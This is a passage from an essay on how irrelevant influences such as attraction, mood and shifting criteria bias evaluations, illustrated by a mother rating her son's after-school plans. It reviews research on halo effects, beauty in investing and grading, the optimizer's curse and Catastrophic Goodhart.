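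Most people would dismiss the last two mothers as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot exclude them by preferring the simplest account. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A program that produces a planner and values that fit the mother's behaviour needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the values, to produce the behaviour itself. The behaviour therefore cannot be much more complex than any pair that fits it. A programmer who already has the behaviour needs only a few more lines to build either the mother who values nothing or a perfectly rational mother who values doing exactly what she does. These empty accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits her behaviour can be.

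The sensible account probably takes longer to write down, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers would have to include that difference. They call the greater complexity of the sensible account a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The result about the mother with reversed values does not depend on this conjecture, because turning a loving mother into one who wants her son to fail takes only two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner, which add almost nothing to the program. These comparisons all assume a programming language in which such operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that what makes a language reasonable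 is an open question.

A more serious rival explanation is that the mother is rational and enjoys the teacher's company. This explanation adds a value to the program where the other adds a bias, so the program's length gives little reason to choose between them.

Their appendix contains a case much like the mother's. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, takes his confidence to mean that he has the better hand, and calls so that he can win a big pot and feel pleased with himself. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

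An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning, and knew what each part of it stood for, might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. In practice, people would watch how she played when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works, but say it does so only because people already share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

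The counterfactual test needs such an assumption too. Suppose the mother lost interest in the club when a plainer man took it over. Her crush may have misled her, or she may have wanted the teacher's company all along, and the test can't distinguish the two. It can show that his looks influenced her, but we can't call that influence a mistake unless we know what she was supposed to judge. If she is answering a stated question about homework, the observer only has to assume that she is trying to answer it, and can then count the hours her son works. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a much bigger problem when the observer has only her choices to go on, or when the question is about her own values.

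### Methods that add assumptions

Economists have looked for a plausible assumption that is still strong enough to separate two layers of preference. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) imagine a hiring manager who chooses a woman over a man when their qualifications are the same, but chooses the man whenever their qualifications differ. No single ranking of the candidates could produce these choices.

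The mother could do something similar. Suppose either the gym teacher or a plainer tutor might run a maths club or a reading club. She chooses the tutor when both men offer the same subject, because she knows that looks should not matter and leans over backwards. When the subjects differ, she chooses the gym teacher. Her choices then go round in a circle:

tutor's maths > teacher's maths > tutor's reading > teacher's reading > tutor's maths.

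A preference for maths cannot explain this, because in the mixed comparisons she chooses maths once and reading once, and the gym teacher's plan both times.

Cunningham and de Quidt's central assumption, "dilution", is that a hidden preference for an attribute has more influence when the options also differ in other ways. In their model, the value of an option *x* when compared with an alternative *z* is its explicit value plus a hidden component, which depends on how *x* and *z* differ. Suppose the explicit value is 16 for either of the tutor's clubs and 15 for either of the teacher's. If only the man differs, the hidden component is zero and the tutor wins by 16 to 15. If the subject differs as well, the hidden component adds 1 point for the teacher and subtracts 1 from the tutor, so the teacher wins by 16 to 15.

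*Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (2016), the first version of this work, explains the assumption by saying that a mixed decision is less "revealing" about a person's preferences. Cunningham and de Quidt describe three kinds of decision maker for whom the assumption would hold. The mother might sincerely want the teacher's company but follow a rule against choosing him when all else is equal. She might want his company but also want to hide this from the other parents. Or she might have an unconscious good feeling about him, which she discounts when the options differ only in the teacher but cannot isolate when they also differ in subject.

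The difference between these explanations is crucial for a study of unendorsed factors. If a rule or embarrassment is holding her back, the hidden preference is her sincere one. An unconscious association that she believes is irrelevant is a source of error. The same circle of choices fits all three explanations, so the method can show that she has a hidden preference and its direction, but not whether she would endorse it. Unconscious association best suits the mother in the parable, but it is also the least secure explanation mathematically. It satisfies the dilution assumption only in special cases, such as when the options have exactly two attributes, as they do here, or when at most one attribute carries a bias of this kind.

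Cunningham and de Quidt looked for such patterns in data from an experiment by Exley (2016), in which people chose between sure payments and lotteries, with the money going either to themselves or to charity. Of the 86 participants they analysed, 44 made choices that pointed to hidden selfishness at least once. They had to infer some of the comparisons, and the data could not have revealed hidden generosity, so the figure does not show how common either tendency is.

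The method also works with ratings, because a hidden preference can make an option's rating depend on the option shown with it. Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed an experiment by DeSante (2013), in which each participant could award up to $1,500 in total welfare payments to two imaginary applicants whose names suggested their race. If participants had a hidden preference for white applicants, it should have affected awards more when both applicants were of the same race, since many other things could then explain a generally high or low award. The average gap in favour of white applicants was $71 wider in same-race pairs when participants had no information about the applicants' work ethic (p = 0.02), and $66 wider when they did (p = 0.08). This is moderate evidence, and it requires an assumption beyond dilution about what happens when race changes from a difference between the applicants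 to something they share. The result also applies only to averages across participants, because each participant rated only one pair.

In this model, a hidden preference is strongest when a person rates an option on its own. The mother might give the club 17 by itself but 15 next to an identical club run by a plainer man, where the irrelevance of looks would be obvious. A gap between the two ratings does not show which one to trust. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, observes that people often reverse their preferences between separate and joint evaluation simply because some features are hard to assess alone. A mother who reads that a club has 40 minutes of supervised reading a week may have no idea whether that is a lot until she sees another club's timetable. Sunstein also notes that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

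Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a method for welfare economics that avoids guessing at hidden values. They describe each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that might affect the choice but should not affect an outsider's view of what is good for the chooser. Option A is unambiguously better than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. If the mother chooses the library when the brochure has no photograph and the club when it has one, the method ranks neither above the other.

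To get further, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that she made while misunderstanding her options, which they would identify from evidence such as what she noticed or remembered. If they discarded the choices she made when the photograph was shown, the remaining choices would favour the library. But a mother who valued the teacher's company could say that she was misinformed when the photograph was missing, since she did not know who ran the club. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but resolving it requires a judgement about which information is relevant.

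In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question the purpose of such corrections. They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and try to "purify" her choices by removing the errors the shell introduces. This approach assumes that the inner agent has coherent preferences that do not depend on the setting, and they find no support for that in psychology. They imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect reasoning, attention and self-control. She might still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and more like fruit when the fruit is there, without having made any mistake. If so, she has no undistorted preference between cake and fruit to recover.

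Their objection is compatible with people making ordinary errors, such as misreading a timetable. Like the objection that there are many possible ideal advisors, it is strongest when the mother asks what would be best for the family and counts her own enjoyment. She might value the teacher's company at 2 points with his photograph in front of her and at nothing a week later, though she understands the facts equally well both times. If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, there may be no further fact about how much she really values it.

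## How attraction and mood enter a judgement unnoticed

Whatever the teacher's company is worth to the mother, picturing him must affect her thinking somehow before she arrives at 17. She might think his club involves more work than it does. She might take her pleasure at the thought of the club as a sign that it is good. Or she might judge its contents accurately and then decide that what it happens to offer matters more than she used to think. These mistakes affect her sub-ratings differently, so a check that catches one can miss another.

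### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a favourable impression of one trait spreads to judgements of unrelated traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated their men. The officers had to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but a man who scored well on one tended to score well on all of them. In one set of ratings, physique had a correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Thorndike considered these figures too high and too even to describe real soldiers. He concluded that the officers had let their general opinion of a man influence each rating.

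Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that a correlation between ratings of personality and looks cannot alone prove that one judgement influenced the other. Pleasant people might really be better-looking on average. Raters' tastes in personality and looks might also go together. A college football player might like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student might prefer wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each rater's scores for personality and looks will rise and fall together, even though neither judgement has influenced the other.

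To separate these explanations, they needed people to like or dislike the same man. They showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer who had a fairly strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, enjoyed discussion and respected his students. The others saw him play a cold man who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. On an 8-point scale, average liking for him was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.

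The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Opinion of his accent was about evenly divided after the warm interview but overwhelmingly negative after the cold one.

To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students. They rated his appearance and mannerisms nearly the same in both versions, so what he said had apparently changed how the students who heard him judged these traits. The silent videos cannot rule out that he softened his accent for the warm version, so the result for the accent is a little less secure.

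A halo effect can be weak or strong. In the weak form, the mother knows nothing about the club's timetable and guesses that a man she likes would run a decent homework hour. She could correct this by reading the timetable. In the strong form, she reads the timetable and it seems fuller to her than it would with another man's name at the top, so more information would not necessarily help. Nisbett and Wilson argued that earlier experiments, in which people guessed at strangers' personalities from photographs, had shown only the weak form. In their own experiment, students could see and hear everything they had to rate.

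A small cue may be enough to start a halo effect. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* describes an experiment in which people who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher than people who had heard that he was cold. It made no difference whether the experimenters introduced him as a professor of social psychology or of physical education.

A 1974 study by Landy and Sigall is closer to the mother's mistake, which was to let a man's looks affect her judgement of something he had made. As Nisbett and Wilson describe it, male students rated an essay much higher when they thought its author was an attractive woman than when they thought she was unattractive. The students had the whole essay to read, so they did not need to guess at its quality. The effect was especially strong when the essay was poor. If clubs are like essays, the teacher's looks would raise ratings of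 poor clubs the most.

Attractiveness affects some judgements of a person more than others. Eagly and colleagues (1991) found a moderate effect on average in their meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…*. The effect was largest for judgements of social competence, smaller for intellectual competence, and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. The mother would therefore be more likely to overestimate how well the teacher gets on with a room full of boys than how honest he is.

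### Feelings taken as evidence

People can also base a rating directly on a feeling. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often simplify a difficult judgement by asking themselves how they feel about it. When the mother hears about the club, she thinks of the teacher and her spirits rise a little. She then uses this feeling to rate the club. Because she is thinking about the club, she mistakes her pleasure at the thought of the teacher for a response to the club and gives it a higher score.

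If this account is right, the feeling should lose its influence once she traces it to something irrelevant. Schwarz and Clore tested this by telephoning fewer than a hundred students on sunny or rainy days and asking how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were less satisfied on rainy days. But when the interviewer pretended to be calling from another city and began by asking about the weather, the difference largely disappeared. Presumably the question reminded the students why they felt gloomy, so they no longer took the feeling as a sign that their lives were going badly.

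Later studies have cast doubt on this result. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared weather records with survey answers from more than a million Americans and found that weather had very little to do with how satisfied people said they were. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies for *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* and found that the effects of mood were generally small and inconsistent.

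The theory could still be right about the mother. Most people have had years to form an opinion of their own lives, so they may not need to consult their mood. She has no settled opinion of a club she heard about this morning. Her feeling is also a response to someone in the plan, so it would be easier to mistake for a response to the plan than a feeling caused by rain. These are reasons to test the theory on new plans, but the weather experiment is now only weak evidence for it.

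### Criteria that shift to fit a favourite

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a male or female applicant for chief of police. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but had little experience on the street. Participants considered education more important for the job when the educated applicant was a man, which helped him. They did not see male applicants as better educated or more streetwise than women with the same records. For a post in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of women.

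In another experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex no longer discriminated. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped to cause the preference and were not just an excuse participants thought of afterwards. The experiments were fairly small and the applicants were imaginary. The participants' preferences came from ideas about which sex suited which job, so applying the result to attraction means assuming that attraction shifts criteria in the same way.

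The mother could do the same without misjudging anything about the club. She correctly gives the library 16 points and the club 15. Changing the weights on work and behaviour can't put the club ahead, because it isn't better on either, so she needs another criterion. Suppose it occurs to her that boys also need self-confidence, for which the library deserves a 5 and the club an 8, and she counts it at half weight. The library now has 16 + 2.5 = 18.5 points and the club has 15 + 4 = 19.

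Every sub-rating in this calculation is accurate, so a friend who checked them would find nothing wrong. The friend would have to ask whether the mother would have thought of confidence if a plainer man had run the club. If the gym teacher had supervised the library instead, the mother might have decided that quiet mattered. Confidence is a good thing to want for a child, so the shift is easy to defend and hard to detect. Her judgement is still corrupted if she counted confidence only because of the teacher's looks.

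### Why the evaluator rarely notices

After the students had rated the Belgian lecturer, Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for him had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether those three characteristics had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said the characteristics had made them like him less, which was roughly the reverse of what had happened. In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly.

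Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the students who saw the cold lecturer might have been partly right, since his accent may have been unattractive and made him less likable. If so, the students who saw the warm version were wrong to believe that his accent had made no difference.

In a longer paper from the same year, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence of this kind and argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. A person may be unaware of what influenced her, unaware that her response has changed, or unaware that the influence caused the change. The mother knows about the gym teacher and knows she gave his club a 17, but she doesn't realise that he affected the rating. If someone asked her to explain it, Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to give a plausible reason for liking a club, such as its homework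 hour, which a stranger who had read the brochure might also give.

In one well-known experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

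Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised this evidence in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before. She will often end up with the last pair, but position has only affected the order of her comparisons. When she says she chose the pair for its quality, she may be describing her actual thinking. Newell and Shanks argued that a fair test of awareness has to ask about the immediate cause of the choice, soon after the choice, with questions sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. They thought much of the research on unconscious influences had failed to do this, and that the studies that did measure awareness properly gave only weak evidence for such influences.

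The lecturer experiment withstands this criticism better than the stocking experiment does. Nisbett and Wilson varied how likable the man was, then asked students within minutes whether this had affected their judgements, using a scale that allowed them to report a slight effect. But there may be a simpler explanation for the students' denials than a hidden mental process. Each student saw only one version of the lecturer. To know that liking him had improved her opinion of his accent, she would have had to know what she would have thought of it if she had disliked him.

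The mother has the same difficulty, because she has never seen the club without its teacher. She could be aware of every thought she had and still not know that her rating would otherwise have been 15. So her sincere denial is poor evidence that the crush had no effect, whichever side is right about introspection. The dispute matters more for what a friend should ask her. If Newell and Shanks are right, she may be unable to say whether the crush raised her rating but able to say whether the teacher came to mind while she was thinking about the homework.

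### Attractive people with business plans

Investors often hear a plan from the person who wants to carry it out, which makes them the closest well-studied counterpart to the mother. Brooks, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men*, began with videos of entrepreneurs pitching business plans to a panel of investors at three American competitions. They sampled 30 winning pitches and 60 losing ones, and asked 60 other investors, who did not know the results, to rate the entrepreneurs' looks. Men were more likely to win than women, and attractive men were more likely to win than unattractive men. Looks made no significant difference among the women.

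The 36 percent advantage that the paper attributes to attractiveness comes from an odds ratio of 1.36 for the interaction between gender and attractiveness. That ratio compares the effect of looks among men with their effect among women, not attractive men with plain ones. Comparing attractive men with plain ones would require combining it with the odds ratio for attractiveness itself, which the paper's table gives as 0.05. Read literally, 0.05 would mean that good looks sharply lowered everyone's odds. This contradicts the paper's own graph, so the table probably contains a labelling error. The sample also included only 20 women.

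Another problem with the competitions is that the investors who rated the entrepreneurs' looks had watched them pitch. Nisbett and Wilson's students thought better of a man's appearance when they liked what he said, so a good pitch might have made a man look more handsome.

In one of two experiments by Brooks and colleagues, 521 participants watched two video pitches for real veterinary technology companies. The pitches had fixed scripts, and a man's voice was randomly assigned to narrate one and a woman's the other. Participants then chose a company to fund and earned more if they picked the one that a panel of experts had rated higher. They chose the company with the male voice 68 percent of the time. They also chose whichever video came first 58 percent of the time, though few investors would defend order as a reason to fund a company. The videos showed pictures of the products but not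 the entrepreneurs, so the experiment tested the effect of gender but not of looks.

The other experiment added a photograph of either an attractive or a less attractive person of the same sex as the narrator. Each of 194 participants watched one pitch and rated how likely they would be to invest, from 1 to 7. Pitches averaged 5.21 with the attractive man's photograph and 4.59 with the less attractive man's (p = 0.024). They averaged 4.14 with the attractive woman's and 4.35 with the less attractive woman's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also thought the pitch more logical and more "fact based" when a man read it, although the script was the same. This resembles a halo effect, since the narrator's sex, an irrelevant factor, altered their opinion of the plan's contents as well as their willingness to invest.

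The attractive man's advantage was about a tenth of the 7-point scale's range. A tenth of the mother's 20-point scale is 2 points, as the parable assumes. Later findings conflict even on the direction of the effect.

Schreiber, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *An Attractiveness Bias?*, showed 106 experienced male investors a pitch by one of two actresses, who read the same script. The investors judged the more attractive actress more competent, and put their likelihood of taking her proposal further at 69 out of 100, compared with 57 for the other actress. The researchers had expected the more attractive actress to seem less competent, because of stereotypes about women and business. Differences in perceived competence explained part of the effect of attractiveness, which is consistent with a halo effect. Because the study used only two actresses, differences in how they spoke or carried themselves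 could also have contributed.

In *Mirror, mirror*, Seigner and Milanov (2023) used software to score the profile pictures of people behind 7,447 projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds projects in return for rewards. Attractiveness helped women reach their funding goal more than it helped men, although there was no significant difference in how much money they raised. Among technology projects, attractive men did worse. In *Revisiting the Role of Gender and Beauty in Entrepreneurship*, Deng (2025) ran a large conceptual replication of the 2014 study, testing the same ideas by different methods. Women raised 12.9 percent less than men, which supports the earlier finding about gender. But attractive entrepreneurs were less successful, and this was significant only for men, the group that good looks were expected to help.

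| Evidence | Attractive men | Attractive women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 pitches at three competitions | Did better | No significant difference |
| One pitch with a photograph, 194 participants | Did better | No significant difference |
| One pitch by two actresses, 106 male investors | Not tested | Did better |
| 7,447 Kickstarter projects | Gained less from looks than women; did worse in technology | Gained more from looks than men |
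| Conceptual replication of 2025 | Did worse | No significant effect |

The settings differ a great deal, and an investor meeting an entrepreneur in person may respond differently from someone browsing a website. *The Effects of Physical Attractiveness on Job-Related Outcomes*, a meta-analysis by Hosoda and colleagues (2003), suggests a more consistent advantage in employment. Attractive people did better on average, and professionals favoured them as much as students did. Giving evaluators job-relevant information did not remove the effect, though it was smaller in the meta-analysis's more recent studies. A presenter's appearance seems to change a plan's rating sometimes, but the evidence does not support a general rule that attractive people's plans are rated higher.

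Even if investors reliably favour good-looking entrepreneurs, their judgement may be sound. If customers prefer to buy from good-looking people, looks can help investors predict sales. Brooks and colleagues made a similar point about gender, noting that investors might rationally avoid companies they expect others to discriminate against.

### Grades with and without faces

A grade is supposed to measure a student's work, so irrelevant influences on it are easier to identify. *Student beauty and grades under in-person and remote teaching* (Mehic, 2022) studied 307 engineering students at Lund University in Sweden. A jury of 74 people rated the students' attractiveness from photographs, with about 37 ratings per face. The mathematics and physics courses relied almost entirely on written exams, while courses in subjects such as business and marketing also had seminars, presentations and group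 assignments, which gave teachers more chance to get to know students.

When teaching was in person, attractive students had higher grades in the less quantitative courses. A student one standard deviation above average in looks scored between 0.05 and 0.08 standard deviations higher, a small difference. Looks and grades were not significantly related in mathematics and physics.

In March 2020 the pandemic moved all teaching online without changing the structure of the courses, and teachers saw much less of their students. Any grade advantage that attractive students owed to favouritism should therefore have shrunk, while any advantage they owed to better work should have survived. Mehic found that attractive women's grades fell in the less quantitative courses, while attractive men kept their advantage. He concluded that the women had benefited from discrimination, and that beauty helped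 the men do better work, perhaps because attractive men are more persistent or more influential in a group.

The comparison is ingenious, but the results are fragile. They rest on only five year groups, and the finding for men depends partly on a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The finding for women is odd because, in the regression that shows the fall, their looks had almost no relationship with their grades in these courses before the switch. The estimates therefore look more like a new disadvantage than the loss of an old advantage. Going online also changed how students worked together, so a socially confident student might have lost a real advantage in group work that had nothing to do with bias. And some students still had their cameras on, so the switch didn't hide every face.

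*Does Beauty Matter in Undergraduate Education?* (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2015) found little sign of bias at an American women's college. The study used the records of 794 graduates and identity photographs that college staff had taken in the first year, so the students had not chosen flattering pictures. At least 50 students from a college in another state rated each photograph. The admissions reviewers, who had almost never seen the applicants, rated attractive applicants no better than others with the same test scores. Professors did see the students, and in some versions of the analysis attractive women had very slightly higher grades than others with the same test scores and admission ratings, but this difference did not hold up in other versions.

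Deryugina and Shurchkov found that any advantage attractive students had did not vary significantly with class size or the professor's sex, as it might have if professors had been favouring them. They concluded that any advantage was not due to bias. That inference is weaker than the main result, since a bias could be the same in every kind of class. Most of the roughly 5,000 graduates invited to take part did not, so those who did may not have been typical.

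Looks also seem to matter when students rate their teachers. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Physical appearance may influence faculty teaching evaluations, study says* (2003), the economist Daniel Hamermesh compared ratings of 94 instructors' photographs with student evaluations of the 463 classes they taught, and found that beauty had a substantial influence. But if students pay more attention to a good-looking lecturer, they may also learn more from him, so the comparison cannot show how much of his higher rating is deserved.

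### The judge's own attraction

Most of these studies measure how attractive a panel of strangers finds someone. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, whom the other parents may find ordinary. Averaging 37 people's opinions of a face measures conventional good looks well, but it removes the differences in taste that decide who has a crush on whom. If evaluators respond to their own attraction, a study that uses the panel's average will tend to underestimate the effect. A crush that has grown over a year of conversations at the school gate may also affect judgement quite differently from a first look at a photograph.

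Schreiber and colleagues measured attraction more directly by asking each investor, "To what degree were you physically attracted to the founder?" Investors who reported more attraction also judged her more competent and were more willing to take her proposal further. But they answered this question after watching the pitch and assessing the company. Being impressed by her plan might have made an investor find her more attractive, just as students who liked what the Belgian lecturer said thought better of his face. Because the actresses were assigned at random, the study can show that something about the woman on the screen affected the men's judgements, but it cannot show that the cause was each man's attraction to her.

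The people in these studies usually wrote the work being judged, or at least presented it. An investor who backs an entrepreneur is betting partly on her ability, so his opinion of her is relevant to the plan. The gym teacher appears in the boy's plan but did not write it. He is relevant because he runs the club, but he would matter much less if the boy planned to do his homework alone on a bench outside the gym.

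For *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues worked with a South African lender that sent loan offers to more than 50,000 former customers. The lender randomly varied both the interest rate and the design of the letter, so the researchers could compare the effect of a design with that of a rate cut. Including an incidental photograph of an attractive woman increased demand for loans by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, for example from 8 percent a month to 6 percent.

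The woman in the photograph had no bearing on the cost of the loan, so this is probably the clearest case of an offer becoming more popular because of someone who merely appears in it. But Bertrand and colleagues tested many features of the letters and could not predict which ones would matter, so any single result is less certain. They also measured whether customers borrowed and did not ask them to rate the offer. The photograph may have made the loan seem better, or it may only have persuaded more people to finish the letter.

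In a more direct test, experimenters would ask parents how they felt about several teachers well before showing them any plans. They would then choose at random which teacher's name appeared on an otherwise identical timetable, and ask each parent how hard her child would work under it. They would compare her rating with those of parents who knew just as much about the teacher's patience and record but had no particular feelings for him. If a parent's earlier attraction predicted a higher rating for the same timetable, the experimenters could look at her sub-ratings and choice of criteria to see how the attraction had affected her judgement.

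## Why choosing the top-rated option selects for error

An experiment of that kind might find that a crush on the gym teacher adds only half a point to a parent's rating of a typical plan, which would rarely matter if she were judging one plan on its own. But if she rates a long list and picks the top plan, its rating isn't typical. A plan can reach the top because it is good or because she has rated it too high, and for most top plans both are partly true. This happens even in the simplest case, where the parent has no crush and makes only random errors.

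### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the library and the club are each worth exactly 15 points, and the mother's rating of each is independently equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Both ratings are unbiased, meaning their errors cancel on average. She picks whichever plan scores higher. Three times in four, at least one plan gets a 17, so the winner's rating is 17; otherwise, both get 13. The winner's average rating is therefore 16, a point more than either plan is worth.

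Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, using a similar example. If a decision maker takes her estimates at face value and picks the highest, she should expect to be disappointed on average, even if she has no tendency to overestimate. As van Zwet and Cator (2021) explain in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink*, unbiasedness describes a rating before anyone has looked at it, and it need not hold for a rating picked because it was high.

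The curse arises only when the errors differ between the options. If the mother rated both plans in the same good or bad mood, so that both came out at 17 or both at 13, the winner's rating would average 15, and she would not be disappointed on average. If one error were always the opposite of the other, the winner would score 17 every time.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any number of options. As before, *V* is an option's true value and *R* is its rating. Let "top" be the option with the highest rating and "best" the option with the highest true value, which the chooser doesn't know. Then

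*R*(top) − *V*(top) ≥ *R*(top) − *V*(best) ≥ *R*(best) − *V*(best).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right-hand one because no option is rated higher than the winner. The best option's rating is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero. On average, therefore, the winner's rating is at least as high as its true value. The two are equal on average only if the winner is certain to be the best option.

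The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much they differ. When three options have the same true value and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's rating is too high by 0.85 points on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. A table in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, implies 2.51 for a hundred. If the standard deviation were 2 points, all these figures would double.

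Options of equal value are the worst case, because only error separates them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the figures they first published for this case were wrong. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them after a reader noticed the mistake, although Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones.

| Separation | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
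|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the gap between options is the size of a typical error, and the chooser finds the best one nearly three times in four. Judging by the old figure, she could almost ignore the curse in this case, but the corrected figure means she should expect whatever she picks to fall short of its rating by more than half a standard deviation.

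### Adding the crush

Unlike a passing mood, the mother's crush favours the same plans every time. But plans differ in how much they involve the gym teacher, so the crush raises some ratings more than others. When she chooses from a long list, these differences affect her choice in the same way as random errors would.

To see how much, let *U* be the amount of the teacher's company that a plan offers, and measure both *U* and *V* from the average plan on the list. Her rating is

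*R* = *V* + *bU*,

where *b* says how strongly his company affects her, and *bU* is the corruption. Assume for now that *V* and *U* are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_U, and that she makes no other errors.

The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(σ_V² + *b*²σ_U²). Let *m*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten. The top rating among *n* plans is on average *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. When a rating is the sum of two independent normal parts, each part accounts on average for a share of it equal to that part's share of the variance. Corruption's share is *b*²σ_U² / (σ_V² + *b*²σ_U²). Multiplying this by the expected top rating gives

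expected corruption of the winner = *b*²σ_U² / √(σ_V² + *b*²σ_U²) × *m*(*n*).

The winner's expected true value has the same form, with σ_V² on top instead.

For example, if both standard deviations are 1 and *b* is 0.5, corruption makes up a fifth of the variance, and therefore a fifth of the winner's rating, regardless of the list's length.

| Plans considered | Winner's rating | Winner's true value | Winner's corruption | True value if *b* were 0 |
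|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

The corruption in the winning plan nearly quadruples when the list grows from three plans to a thousand, even though the crush is no stronger. If the plans' true totals on the mother's 20-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner among a hundred plans has about 1.1 points of corruption, while the average plan has none.

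Even so, she does better with the longer list. The winner's true value rises along with its corruption, and she always gets about nine-tenths of the value she could have had without the crush. With a stronger crush she would lose more. If *b* were 1, so that the teacher's company moved her ratings as much as real merit does, the loss would be 29 percent of the attainable value, but she would still gain from looking at more plans.

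Evaluating more plans raises the true value of the chosen one only slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula *m*(*n*) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which grows slowly because it depends on *n* only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 takes 900 more evaluations and adds about as much true value as going from 3 to 10, which takes seven.

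### When a longer search stops helping

This result depends on the normal distribution, where extreme values are so rare that a very high rating almost always comes from a plan with a high *V* and a fairly high *U*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x* as *x* grows. The sizes of financial gains and losses are a familiar example.

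Suppose *V* is still normal, but the chance that corruption exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. A plan could be rated 10 because it has a true value of 5 and 5 points of corruption. The chance of a true value above 5 is about 3 in 10 million and the chance of corruption above 5 is 1 in 125, so the chance of both is roughly 2 in a billion. The chance that an ordinary plan gets 10 points of corruption, and so the same rating, is about 1 in 1,000, so almost every plan rated 10 is an ordinary plan.

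Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They imagined a chooser who accepts any option rated above a pass mark and then raises the mark. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average of all options, which is no better than picking at random. If the errors have light enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit. So in a long enough search, a modest crush whose effects have a heavy tail could do more damage than a strong one whose effects are normally distributed.

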